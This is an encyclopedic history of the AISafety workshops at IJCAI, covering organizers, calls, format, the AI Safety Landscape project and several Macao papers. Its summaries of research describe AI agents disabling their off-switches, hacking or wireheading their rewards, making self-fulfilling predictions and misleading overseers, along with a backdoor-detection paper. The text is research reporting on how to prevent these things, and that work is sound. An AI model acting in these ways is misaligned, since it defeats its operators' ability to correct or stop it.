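# The AISafety workshop series at IJCAI

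## How the workshop began, who ran it and what it asked for

AISafety was a peer-reviewed workshop on the safety of artificial intelligence. It ran six times at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), first in Macao in August 2019 and last in Jeju, South Korea, in August 2024. Its organizers wanted safety engineers and AI alignment researchers to work on shared problems. Safety engineers judge whether cars, aircraft and industrial machines are safe enough to use. Alignment researchers study how to make AI systems, including systems more capable than today's, pursue what people intend.

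IJCAI is one of the oldest general conferences on AI. It first met in 1969, and the Macao meeting was the 28th. Researchers also propose and organize dozens of workshops, which are smaller meetings on a single subject that run alongside the main program. IJCAI's list for 2026 has 40, planned to last from half a day to two days. Workshops accept short papers, unfinished work and position papers that the main conference would usually reject, and much of their value lies in the discussion.

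In the AISafety 2019 call for papers, the organizers promised each paper two or three reviewers from the program committee. Review was single-blind, so reviewers knew who the authors were, but authors did not know who the reviewers were. Authors could submit a technical paper of six or seven pages, a position paper of two to four, or a one-page proposal for a talk. Submissions closed on 18 May, and authors were to hear by 7 June. For 2020, the organizers said they would also welcome papers that IJCAI had rejected, and authors could attach the old reviews if they wished. Accepted papers went into CEUR-WS, a free online series of workshop proceedings. The *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2019* (2019) came out on 30 July, twelve days before the workshop opened.

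### Two communities, one name

In August 2020 Francis Rhys Ward wrote *A tale of two research communities*, a University of York post, to explain why people who talk about "AI safety" so often mean different things and to introduce the two communities to each other. Ward had worked at York on the assurance of autonomous systems and was about to start a doctorate at Imperial College London.

A safety engineer asks whether a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. The usual approach, in Ward's account, is to set safety requirements and then generate evidence that the system meets them, drawing on expert knowledge, testing, verification and regulation. One of his examples is systematically analysing the hazards of a collaborative robot before it shares a workspace with people. Another is using simulation to gather evidence about autonomous vehicles. For machine learning, he pointed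 to *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, which divides development into stages, from data collection to operation, and sets out what an engineer should be able to show at each. Engineers call this work assurance and often present the result as an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. The evidence has to persuade someone outside the project, such as a regulator, and it concerns a system that exists or soon will.

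Alignment researchers study how to get machines to want to do what people want them to do. Ward started from the standard model of an AI agent as something that maximizes an expected score. He argued that nobody can write everything people care about into such a score, and that an agent pursuing an incomplete one has dangerous incentives by default. He used an example from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley: a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop anyone who tries to switch it off, because it can't fetch coffee when it is off. Early alignment work used decision theory and game theory. Later researchers turned to experiments on existing techniques, hoping to learn about future systems. The field therefore produces a different kind of evidence, either a proof about an idealized agent or a failure in a small system that might recur in a larger one. Such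 evidence would not persuade a regulator that a given product is safe, and it isn't intended to.

Engineers and alignment researchers disagree most sharply about requirements. An engineer can show that a system meets its requirements only if someone has written them down, and alignment researchers doubt that anyone can do so for a highly capable agent. Alignment researchers, however, have much less practice in deciding how much evidence is enough to put a system into use. Ward thought engineers would gain from appreciating the problems around more general AI, and alignment researchers from engineering methods. The two groups also use some of the same terms differently. Ward reproduced a scheme from the AI company DeepMind that divides AI safety into specification, robustness and assurance, but "assurance" there means monitoring and controlling a system in operation, which is narrower than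 what engineers mean by it.

### From Västerås to Macao

The attempt to bring these people together began at SAFECOMP, the International Conference on Computer Safety, Reliability and Security. A European committee on industrial computer systems established the conference in 1979, according to SAFECOMP's *Conference Program and Practical Information* (2018). Its 2018 meeting in Västerås, Sweden, hosted the first International Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering (WAISE) on 18 September. Faria (2018), in *WAISE 2018*, forwarded the call for papers to a mailing list for system-safety specialists. The workshop's organizers were Huáscar Espinoza of CEA LIST, a French public research institute; Orlando Avila-García of the technology company Atos; Rob Alexander of the University of York; and Andreas Theodorou of the University of Bath. Their steering committee already included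 people from both sides, among them Russell and Mark Nitzberg from alignment and Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, a specialist in the safety of automated vehicles. The organizers wrote that approaches to AI safety ranged from pure theory to pure engineering practice, and that building safe machines would take both.

Seven weeks after Västerås, submissions closed for SafeAI, a workshop at the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). This took the subject from a conference of safety engineers to one of AI researchers. SafeAI met in Honolulu on 27 January 2019 with 22 papers. The program, published by Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), had a session on automated driving next to one on "New Paradigms in AI and AGI Safety". Sandeep Neema of DARPA, the US military's research agency, spoke on assured autonomy, and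 Peter Eckersley on why an artificial general intelligence should not have a utility function. An IBM team won the prize for best paper with a method of detecting backdoors, hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a neural network. CSER helped organize the workshop because, according to its *SafeAI Workshop* (2019), such workshops embed safety in the wider field and give good safety research somewhere to appear.

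AISafety followed in Macao on 11 and 12 August 2019. The *Proceedings of the AAAI Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2019* (2019) had five editors, four of whom served on AISafety's organizing committee with four newcomers. The fifth, Mauricio Castillo-Effen of Lockheed Martin, joined later. Only Espinoza helped to organize the first edition of all three workshops.

| | WAISE | SafeAI | AISafety |
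|---|---|---|---|
| First edition | Västerås, September 2018 | Honolulu, January 2019 | Macao, August 2019 |
| Host conference | SAFECOMP | AAAI | IJCAI |
| Host's main audience | Safety engineers, academic and industrial | AI researchers | AI researchers |
| First organizers | Four, including Espinoza | Five, including Espinoza | Eight, four of them from SafeAI |
| Reviewers per paper | At least three | Two or three | Two or three |
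| Proceedings | Springer | CEUR-WS | CEUR-WS |
| Latest edition found | Valencia, September 2026 | Washington, February 2023 | Jeju, August 2024 |

Of the three workshops, only WAISE is known to have run in 2026. Its host, an engineers' conference that now spells its name SafeComp, scheduled the ninth edition for 22 September. The main sessions in SafeComp's *Conference Scientific Program* are still on engineering topics such as fault tolerance, hazard analysis and testing. The other two workshops were held at AI conferences. SafeAI, at AAAI, seems to have stopped after 2023, the year of the *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2023 (SafeAI 2023)* (2023). Its website, *The AAAI's Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety*, still has the deadlines for that edition. SafeAI is not among the 35 workshops that Akinli-Kocak, Bianco and colleagues list for AAAI's 2024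 conference, the 49 that Alon, Annunziata and colleagues list in *Reports of the Workshops Held at the 2025 AAAI Conference*, or the first 36 workshops that Abbasi-Asl, Ali and colleagues cover in *Reports of the Workshops Held at the 2026 AAAI Conference*. AISafety is absent from IJCAI's 2026 list.

### The eight organizers in Macao

Espinoza connected the workshop to safety engineering. The WAISE organizers had named him as their contact, and he is listed first on the committees of all three workshops. He kept his connections from Västerås, and all three of his WAISE co-founders helped with the 2024 workshop. Pedroza, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *The IJCAI-24 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (AISafety2024)*, name Theodorou as a fellow organizer and thank the other two, Alexander and Avila-García, for reviewing papers. By then Espinoza had moved to Chips JU in Belgium, a European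 Union partnership that funds semiconductor research.

José Hernández-Orallo, of the Universitat Politècnica de València, studies how to measure intelligence in machines, animals and people, the subject of his book *The Measure of All Minds* (2017). That interest shows in the Macao call, where the organizers asked how measures of a system's capability and generality relate to its level of risk. He had earlier written, with three co-authors, a survey of the characteristics of AI systems that matter for safety, which was a candidate for the best-paper prize in Honolulu. He also submitted the Macao proceedings to CEUR-WS.

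Xiaowei Huang, of the University of Liverpool, works on the formal verification of neural networks. In a 2017 paper, he and colleagues at Oxford described a way to search for small changes to an input, such as a photograph of a road sign, that make a network misclassify it. If an exhaustive search finds none, the network is safe for that input against that set of changes. The guarantee is narrow, but it is the sort of evidence engineers ask for, and it can be given for a network that nobody programmed by hand.

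Han Yu, of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, worked on AI ethics and on federated learning, in which several parties train a shared model without pooling their data. Freddy Lecue, of the aerospace and defence company Thales, worked on explainable AI. Cynthia Chen was at the University of Hong Kong and later moved to ETH Zurich. The remaining two, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Richard Mallah, came from organizations concerned with extreme risks. Ó hÉigeartaigh was at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which also sponsored the workshop, and Mallah was at the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit.

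So the committee had people from both sides, but not from the places where most alignment research was going on. Ward named five of these: DeepMind, OpenAI, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Center for Human-Compatible AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. None of the eight committee members listed an affiliation with any of them. WAISE, the engineers' workshop, did at least have Russell and Nitzberg on its steering committee.

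### The call of 2019

The organizers observed that people were dropping out of the control loop of machines that learn. They claimed that the technical foundations and assumptions of traditional safety engineering were "inadequate" for systems in which learning algorithms act on the physical world with growing autonomy. This was a stronger claim than the WAISE organizers had made a year earlier, when they wrote that existing engineering and legal mechanisms "need to be revisited". But the WAISE organizers had given more of the reasoning, explaining that engineers used to fit a system to its environment by modelling and programming it, whereas a learning system adapts through statistical models that people find hard to inspect. They considered this especially troublesome in a machine that acts on its own. In conventional software, an engineer can trace a requirement such as "stop for pedestrians"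 to the code that implements it, but a trained network has no such line of code.

The Macao organizers also wanted authors to consider how the problems of present-day systems connect with research on future ones, "up to and including Artificial General Intelligence" (AGI), meaning AI that can handle the full range of tasks people can. AGI was not in the WAISE call. It first appeared with SafeAI, and the AISafety organizers reused 17 of the 18 topics on SafeAI's list, replacing the effect of uncertainty with explainable AI.

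Seven of the 18 belong mainly to engineering:

- Safety in system architectures, or arranging components so that an error in a learned part does not become an accident.
- Continuous verification and validation, which means checking that a system meets its specification, and that the specification is the right one, throughout the system's life.
- Runtime monitoring and adaptation, in which a separate mechanism watches a system at work and adjusts or stops it when it leaves safe limits.
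- Standards and certification, the rules for a class of products and an independent body's finding that a product complies.
- Accountability and liability, or who answers for harm.
- The safety of human-machine interaction, including what happens when a person misreads what a machine is about to do.
- Experience from industry, for example in health care, cars and robotics.

Six come from alignment research:

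- Side effects, changes an agent makes to its surroundings that its task did not require and its reward does not penalize.
- Corrigibility and interruptibility. A corrigible agent accepts correction from its operators; an interruptible one does not learn to avoid or to seek interruption.
- Reward hacking and training corruption. An agent hacks its reward when it scores well in a way its designers did not intend; corruption is damage to the data or feedback it learns from.
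- Scalable oversight, the problem of supervising a system when people can check only a small part of what it does.
- Loss of values and catastrophic forgetting. A network that learns a new task may lose what it learned before, and that could include its restraints.
- The safety of AGI, and whether generality is itself a source of risk.

The other five serve both communities. One is distributional shift, the gap between a system's training data and what it encounters in use, which the organizers paired with the question of how confident the system should be. Two entries covered explanation and transparency, one covered platforms for evaluating safety, and one covered education. Much of the alignment vocabulary goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that Ward called a seminal overview. The Macao list includes four of the paper's five problems: side effects, reward hacking,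 scalable oversight and distributional shift. The fifth, safe exploration (how an agent can try things out without doing damage), had been on the WAISE list but was dropped. Some entries join a term from each community. "Human-in-the-loop and the scalable oversight problem", for example, pairs an old engineering arrangement with the reasons it may stop working.

### Pitches and panels

The organizers wanted to avoid a day of lectures, so they divided the first day in Macao into sessions in which authors gave short pitches and then sat together on a panel to discuss the individual papers and the issues they had in common. Authors therefore had to be ready for questions about the whole session's subject. The second day was for the AI Safety Landscape, a project to map the field, and combined invited pitches with structured discussion.

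The workshop kept its format, which Pedroza and colleagues describe most fully for the 2024 edition. A chair introduced each session, kept time and moderated questions from the audience. Presenters had ten minutes each and then joined the debate. A discussant gave a prepared public critique of the session's papers, which reviewers had already accepted, and also took part in the debate. Invited speakers had 25 minutes, and keynote speakers 45.

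## Papers from the first edition, Macao 2019

The Macao proceedings contain 21 papers. dblp's *AISafety@IJCAI 2019* (2019), the volume's entry in an online computer science bibliography, lists one invited paper, 13 papers in four sessions and seven posters. Nobody from DeepMind or Berkeley was on the organizing committee, but two of the four papers in the session on reinforcement learning came from DeepMind, and a third had authors at Oregon State University and Berkeley, with support from Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. The next session, on autonomous vehicles, had papers on how natural changes to an input disrupt neural networks, on uncertainty in what a vehicle perceives, and on identifying safety violations in automated driving. Other papers covered adaptive clinical trials, bias in datasets and people's moral judgements about driving dilemmas, and one poster was on why AI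 systems need system-level testing.

### Relative reachability

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, a score its designers attach to outcomes. It has no reason to protect anything the designers left out of the score. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, which they revised in 2019, illustrated the difficulty with a vase and an omelette. An agent that has to cross a room as fast as possible will walk through a vase on the shortest path. An agent that has to make an omelette must break eggs. Both actions are irreversible, so a flat ban on irreversible actions would save the vase but rule out the omelette. They proposed subtracting a penalty from the reward at each step:

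total reward = task reward − β × d(current state; baseline state)

Here d measures how far the world has moved from some baseline, and β sets how heavily that change is penalized. Going around the vase takes the agent only a little more time, so the penalty for breaking it is enough to make the agent go around. The reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking the eggs. The hard part is choosing the baseline and the measure, because a poor choice of either gives the agent new incentives to behave badly.

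The obvious baseline is the agent's starting state. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a sushi restaurant gridworld, a tiny simulated world made of squares, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. Once the customer has eaten the dish, the world can never return to its starting state. The agent can therefore avoid a penalty by taking the dish off the belt before the customer can eat it, which the researchers call interference.

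An inaction baseline, the state the world would be in if the agent had never done anything, removes that incentive because the customer eats the sushi in that case too. But suppose the belt is carrying a vase towards a fall, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. Without the agent, the vase would break, so an intact vase counts as a deviation and the agent incurs a penalty at every later step. Its best plan is to lift the vase off, collect the reward, and put the vase back on the belt to be smashed, which is called offsetting.

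The stepwise inaction baseline avoids both. It compares the present state with the one that would have followed if the agent had done nothing on its last step only. The customer eats the sushi in either case, so the agent has no reason to prevent it. The agent is penalized for rescuing the vase once, when it earns the reward. One step later, the rescued vase is part of the baseline, so returning it to the belt would not reduce the penalty. This comparison alone would miss delayed effects. A vase that the agent has just put on the belt is still intact, and by the time it breaks, the baseline contains a broken vase too. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare the futures that would follow from the two states if the agent did nothing from then on.

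For the measure, they start from reachability. R(x; y) is the expected value of γ raised to the number of steps the agent needs to get from state x to state y, if it takes the best route. The discount γ is at most 1, so a long journey lowers the value. With γ equal to 1, the number of steps stops mattering, and in a world without chance R is 1 if the agent can get to y at all and 0 if it can't. Relative reachability is the average loss of reachability over all states:

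d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The sum runs over every state x, and |S| is the number of states. The current state is s, and the baseline is s′. States that have become easier to reach count as zero.

In a made-up example that is not from the paper, a room contains a box and a lamp. The box is either in the open or in a corner, and the lamp is either on or off, so there are four states. The agent can always switch the lamp on or off. It can push the box into the corner but can't pull it out again. The agent pushes the box into the corner, and γ is 1.

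| State | Reachability if the agent had done nothing | Reachability after the push | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box in the open, lamp on | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Box in the open, lamp off | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Box in the corner, lamp on | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Box in the corner, lamp off | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The push makes two of the four states unreachable, so d is 2/4, or 0.5. Switching the lamp on would carry no penalty, because the agent can switch it off again.

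A simpler measure would depend only on whether the agent can still get back to the baseline. It would give the maximum penalty of 1 for breaking one vase or a hundred, so an agent that has already incurred that penalty has no reason to limit further damage. In one of the gridworlds, the agent must push a box to get past, and any push is irreversible because the agent ends up on the other side of the box. The simpler measure gives any such push the maximum penalty, and with it the agent took the shorter route and wedged the box in a corner. With relative reachability, the agent took the longer route.

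Krakovna and colleagues trained agents for 10,000 episodes with each combination of baseline and measure, and averaged the results over 20 runs. A score of 1 meant the desired behaviour and 0 the harmful one. In the sushi world, relative reachability with the starting-state baseline scored 0, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. In the vase world, the discounted version with the inaction baseline also scored 0, compared with 0.98 for no penalty, so a badly designed penalty can be worse than none. With the stepwise baseline, relative reachability did well in all three worlds.

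Krakovna and colleagues chose β separately for each world, keeping whichever of eight values scored best on what the designers really wanted. Designers who could compute that score for a real robot would have little need for the penalty. The exact method also requires the reachability between every pair of states and a simulator to predict the results of inaction, and Krakovna and colleagues accepted that it was intractable beyond gridworlds. Comparing outcomes with those of inaction is also a problem when inaction is harmful. If a driver on a winding road does nothing, the car will crash, so spilling coffee in the car adds no penalty when compared with the crash.

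### Attainable utility

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019), presented in the same session, took a closely related approach. It built on the 2018 version of relative reachability and introduced the stepwise baseline, which Krakovna and colleagues then adapted. The paper treated reward design as a repeated game in which designers write a reward, watch what the agent does, and correct their mistakes. Correction comes too late if a factory robot has already broken expensive equipment, so the agent should preserve its ability to pursue the corrected reward, even though nobody knows yet what that will be.

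Their solution is to give the agent a set of auxiliary rewards, which can be random, and to penalize changes in its ability to earn them. For each auxiliary reward Rᵢ, let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most the agent could expect to earn over time if it took action a in state s and then devoted itself to Rᵢ. With ∅ standing for doing nothing,

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The agent divides this by the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅), so that the scale of the auxiliary rewards doesn't matter. It then multiplies the result by a weight λ and subtracts it from its task reward. The method is called attainable utility preservation. Relative reachability is roughly a special case in which each state has one auxiliary reward, given for reaching that state.

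The other difference, marked by the vertical bars in the formula, is that the penalty counts gains as well as losses. If an agent about to be switched off disables the switch, it becomes more able to earn almost any reward, and a penalty on losses alone would ignore that gain. Turner and colleagues wanted the agent to accept being switched off. But Krakovna and colleagues pointed out that penalizing every change can also hinder improvements people want.

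Turner and colleagues tested agents in five gridworlds. The relative reachability agent in their comparison had the inaction baseline and counted only losses.

| Agent | Wedging a crate in a corner | Bumping into a person | Disabling the off-switch | Returning a rescued vase to the belt | Blocking a pallet on its way to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner, no penalty | Did it | Did it | Did it | Avoided | Avoided |
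| Relative reachability | Avoided | Avoided | Did it | Did it | Avoided |
| Attainable utility, learned by trial and error | Avoided | Avoided | Did it | Avoided | Avoided |
| Attainable utility, planning with a perfect model | Avoided | Avoided | Avoided | Avoided | Avoided |

Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it had the stepwise baseline and counted gains, so they credited those two choices with most of the difference between it and attainable utility. The table therefore doesn't show that attainable utility is a better measure than reachability. Like the last agent in the table, the relative reachability agent planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model, but it disabled the off-switch because its penalty ignored gains. The trial-and-error learner disabled it because its penalty compares acting with idling for only one step. An agent that idles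 for one step can still disable the switch on the next, so disabling it now changes very little. In Turner and colleagues' worked example, the penalty is 1, whereas comparing with shutdown would give 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at the discount they used.

Turner and colleagues used 30 random auxiliary rewards by default, but their most surprising result was that five were enough to prevent the side effect in the crate world. If abilities to pursue different goals were unrelated, five random goals should almost never have included one that protected the crate. The researchers concluded that these abilities rise and fall together. That is plausible in a small room, where a wedged crate gets in the way of many goals, but results from five gridworlds aren't enough to show how far it holds elsewhere.

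The paper appeared in 2020 at the AAAI/ACM conference on AI, Ethics, and Society as *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, and Turner included it in a doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The relative reachability paper seems to have had no later conference version, but researchers still use ideas from both papers. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise baseline for an agent that imagines the consequences of its actions. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), Overman and Bayati adapted the attainable-utility penalty to language-model agents, noting that the original offered no principled way to set λ and no guarantee about how often an agent would do harm.

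### Drawing an agent's incentives

The other DeepMind paper, *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, offered a way to find bad incentives before anyone builds the system. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) wanted to draw the leading proposals for safe AGI in a common notation so that researchers could compare them. In a causal influence diagram, a square is a decision the agent makes, a diamond is a quantity it tries to maximize, and a circle is anything else that matters. Solid arrows run from causes to effects. Dotted arrows lead into a square from whatever the agent knows when it decides.

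In the diagram for a system that predicts share prices, for example, a circle stands for the user's question, and a dotted arrow leads from it to a square for the answer. Another circle stands for the price a week later. Arrows lead from the answer and the price to a diamond for the reward, which the system gets when the two match. If the answer doesn't affect the market, the system can get the reward only by predicting well.

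If traders read the answer before they trade, the diagram gains an arrow from the answer to the price, and so a path from the answer through the price to the reward. The system can then earn reward by making its prediction come true. In the paper's example, it predicts that a company's shares will be worthless within a week, people believe it, and the company goes bankrupt. The system gets full reward because the prediction was accurate.

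One proposed remedy is a counterfactual oracle, which is rewarded for predicting what would happen if nobody read its answer. Its diagram has a second circle for the price in that imagined world, and the reward depends on that price. The answer can still affect the real price, but no arrow leads from the real price to the reward, so the system gains nothing by changing it. Calculating the reward still requires finding out what the price would have been, and Everitt and colleagues referred to another paper for a training procedure.

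They acknowledged that a diagram describes an agent that understands its situation and maximizes its reward, so it hardly shows mistakes caused by limited reasoning or misleading inputs. The diagram also depends on what the person drawing it decides to include. In the usual diagram of reinforcement learning, the reward function is fixed, so an analyst who relies on it will miss the danger that the agent could tamper with that function. The analyst can show this danger by drawing the reward function as a part of the world that the agent can alter.

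Later attempts to use the diagrams ran into other problems. In *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020), the same diagram fits agents with and without a safety layer, so it can't show what the layer does. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) credits the Macao paper with starting a research agenda, but reports that methods for making an agent indifferent to correction were much harder to draw than expected.

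The diagrams have been most useful where researchers could prove something with them. In 2021, Everitt and others formally defined an incentive to control a variable, and Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, applied the definition to a training method from Google DeepMind. Ordinary training credits an action with everything that follows from it, so the agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward. MONA rewards each action immediately, based partly on an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be. Farquhar and colleagues proved that this removes the incentive, though the agent can still gain by misleading the overseer. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) classes the whole diagram-based approach as descriptive, meaning that an analyst learns what a given system has reason to do but must test separately whether the system does it.

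*Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019), a poster in Macao, applied the diagrams to wireheading, in which an agent gets maximum reward by corrupting its own workings instead of doing its task. It distinguished six targets: the reward signal, the function that computes it, the observations, the process that produces them, the agent's beliefs and the rule that updates them. An agent has reason to tamper with its observations only if its reward depends on them. In gridworld simulations of the first four, agents that planned far enough ahead consistently wireheaded, as the diagrams predicted. Majha and colleagues had done most of the work at an AI Safety Camp in Spain. Research on wireheading has since moved to language models, and *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) treats it as a kind of reward hacking in which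 the agent interferes with the measurement itself.

### The invited paper and the engineers' method

John McDermid, Yan Jia and Ibrahim Habli of the University of York wrote the invited paper, *Towards a Framework for Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems*. They proposed using machine learning to supply some of the evidence for a system's safety case (also called an assurance case), so that engineers could update the case as the system's behaviour changed. McDermid was also due to speak on the second day, according to the University of York's *AI Safety 2019*.

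The method behind such a safety case is much older than machine learning. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, trace it to about 1950 and describe it roughly as follows:

1. Engineers identify the hazards, situations that could lead to harm. A syringe pump that delivers a drug at the wrong rate is one.
2. They look for causes. A fault tree starts from the hazard and works down to basic faults, such as a sticking valve. Other analyses start from a component's known ways of failing and work up, or ask how departures from the intended function could contribute.
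3. They add controls, such as backup components or more rigorous development, until the risk is acceptable and no single failure can cause a hazard.
4. They ask whether the system is safe when everything works as intended. Engineers used to take this for granted, but autonomy has forced them to check.
5. They write up the safety case, which independent reviewers examine and a regulator may use to approve the system.

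The answers depend on where the system will work. McDermid and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot. In a care home, it may have to touch frail people who move unpredictably, so engineers would limit the force it can use and focus on the integrity of its control software. In a factory, the people most at risk are probably maintenance staff, and the best protection may be a way to turn off the robot's autonomy before they start work. Evidence therefore has to be about a known design in a known setting. McDermid and colleagues are wary even of analysing an electric motor without knowing which vehicle it will go into. Engineers also demand more rigorous verification as the possible harm grows.

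By that standard, the gridworld papers offered little. Engineers who wanted to put an attainable-utility penalty in the care-home robot would need to know what value of λ keeps injuries below an acceptable rate, and they could not determine that from the theory or the five gridworlds. The experiments also included no faulty sensors or worn parts, which a hazard analysis would cover from the start.

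The engineers' hazard analysis covers only hazards that somebody has thought of, while the side-effect penalties were meant for those nobody had listed. Fault trees also treat a non-working off-switch as a component failure, but Turner and colleagues showed an agent disabling the switch because doing so earned more reward. A backup switch protects well against a broken component, but much less well against an agent that has the same reason to disable both switches.

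Engineers call it a common cause failure when one cause defeats several safeguards together. In 2025 McDermid and colleagues suggested judging the guardrails on large AI models using the related idea of common mode failures, in which systems fail in the same way at the same time. They also wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had proposed an underlying science for the safety of such models comparable to engineers' analysis of faults and failures.

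York's researchers have continued to take an engineering approach. In *The Safety of Autonomy*, McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues argued that existing safety processes still apply to autonomous systems but need extra methods where machine learning handles perception and decisions. Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi (2025) published *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* in a reliability engineering journal. In July 2026, Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), including McDermid and Habli, issued version 1.1 of *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*. Rob Alexander was one of the founders of WAISE.

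## The AI Safety Landscape project, 2019 to 2021

Safety engineers and alignment researchers used words such as "assurance" in different senses, which made it hard for them to work on shared problems. The AISafety organizers therefore devoted the second day in Macao to the AI Safety Landscape, a project to agree on the field's categories, terms and gaps. In a set of slides from February 2020, *AI Safety Landscape*, Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues described AI safety as a newly recognized field that was stretching the limits of safety engineering. They argued that people needed more agreement on terms to understand one another's theories, technical solutions and unsolved problems.

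The organizers planned a series of workshop reports outlining the subfields that people in AI safety should know, with the needs, challenges, practices and gaps in each. They hoped to eventually turn the outline into a body of knowledge, an agreed account of what practitioners of a discipline should know, like those that already existed for software engineering and project management. They wanted to concentrate on "generally accepted knowledge" that applied to most AI safety problems, which was difficult because people in the field did not yet agree on its scope.

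They named three earlier efforts that they wanted to align with:

- The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Research Landscape* is an interactive map of research agendas and papers. Readers can click on a topic to read about it, or point at a line between two topics to see how they are related.
- The Body of Knowledge from the University of York's Assuring Autonomy International Programme, which McDermid directed, was guidance for people who have to show that robots and other autonomous systems are safe.
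- DeepMind's scheme divided the field into specification, robustness and assurance. Krakovna (2019), in *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report*, described using it to organize a workshop for near-term and long-term safety researchers at another AI conference. Specification covered reward hacking, side effects, preference learning and fairness. Robustness covered adaptation, verification, worst-case robustness and safe exploration.

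These would have been hard to merge. For example, Krakovna put verification under robustness, while engineers at York treated it as a source of evidence for assurance.

### The meetings in Macao and New York

In Macao, each invited pitch was to cover one "dimension" of the Landscape. AISafety also asked for position papers on the project. The organizers wanted the meeting to produce a preliminary agreement on the field's scope, a simple set of top-level categories and a plan for next steps. They accepted that one meeting was too short to discuss any category in detail.

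The next meeting was at Bloomberg's offices on 6 February 2020, the day before SafeAI in New York. By then the organizers were considering an online, interactive knowledge base, with a working group to run it, moderators, and incentives to contribute. Participants advised themselves to "think big, start small". They imagined a tool that would rearrange itself to suit the user's situation, with different entry points for researchers, engineers, regulators, journalists and the public. It would show how one group's terms corresponded to another's, and might be a first step towards standards. Participants were not sure whether a wiki could do all this, and had yet to work out what each group of users would gain from it.

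Participants also objected that the draft categories left out policy and governance, although regulators and policymakers were among the intended users. They proposed splitting "Foundations" into two parts, one for theory and one for context and risk assessment. They thought the top-level category should be either widened to include other properties that make a system trustworthy or split up, perhaps with ethics on its own. They also raised design and implementation, system architecture and interaction between machines as possible gaps, and asked whether systems engineering practices belonged under process.

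One of their questions was whether runtime monitoring should be a subgroup of architecture. That makes sense to an engineer, who sees a monitor as a component to be built into the system, but in DeepMind's scheme, monitoring comes under assurance. Monitoring can have only one place in a single tree of categories, which may be why participants were also interested in mapping terms onto each other. The organizers promised a second draft with a list of what each category covered.

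The next day, SafeAI (2020) set aside ten minutes for the chairs to report on the project, followed by a session of two papers on considerations for the Landscape. One proposed a field of AI forensics, and the other, by John Burden and Hernández-Orallo, explored safety in degrees of generality, capability and control.

Espinoza and colleagues reported that representatives of more than a dozen organizations had offered to help. They expected the main contributors to include York's programme, the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory and DEEL, a French and Canadian research project on dependable machine learning. They planned to release a specification within a couple of months, covering the Landscape's form, its revised categories, and how to govern and sustain it. The next meeting was to be at IJCAI in Japan.

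### Whether to include artificial general intelligence

At Bloomberg's offices, the participants also discussed whether the Landscape should include AGI. One argument for including it was that many AGI safety issues, such as value alignment and explainability, have counterparts in present-day systems. A system that recommends medical treatment can pursue the wrong objective without being generally intelligent, so research on the general problem of value alignment may help with such systems too.

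However, AGI was still hypothetical, and some of its safety issues would not arise until someone built systems much more powerful than existing ones. Work on those issues might therefore be of little use to engineers and regulators in the near term. For example, an engineer certifying a syringe pump does not need to know how a superhuman planner would respond to being switched off.

The objection is about what certain readers need, so it is a weaker reason for leaving AGI out of a map of the whole field. Without AGI, the Landscape would have omitted much of the research that alignment researchers had brought to Macao. Separate entry points could have let regulators skip the AGI section. Espinoza and colleagues recorded both arguments but did not decide between them.

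The participants had related doubts about risk assessment. They asked how anyone could validate and approve systems with many "unknown unknowns", and whether engineers needed to replace their usual approaches with something closer to the study of machine behaviour. They wanted the social sciences to play a large role, including economics, and psychology for complex interactions between people and machines.

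Hernández-Orallo (2020) put near and distant problems on one scale in *AI Safety Landscape*, a two-page paper for a conference on dependable computer systems. Its subtitle was "From short-term specific system engineering to long-term artificial general intelligence". He and his fellow organizers had made the same point in the SafeAI call for 2020: "We must also bridge short-term with long-term issues, idealistic with pragmatic solutions". They considered this necessary for building and operating truly safe systems.

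### McDermid and Jia's three layers

The organizers again asked for position papers on the Landscape (AISafety, 2020). The workshop was planned for Yokohama in July 2020 but met online in January 2021. Its Landscape session had only one paper, McDermid and Jia's *Safety of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), according to dblp's *AISafety@IJCAI 2020* (2020).

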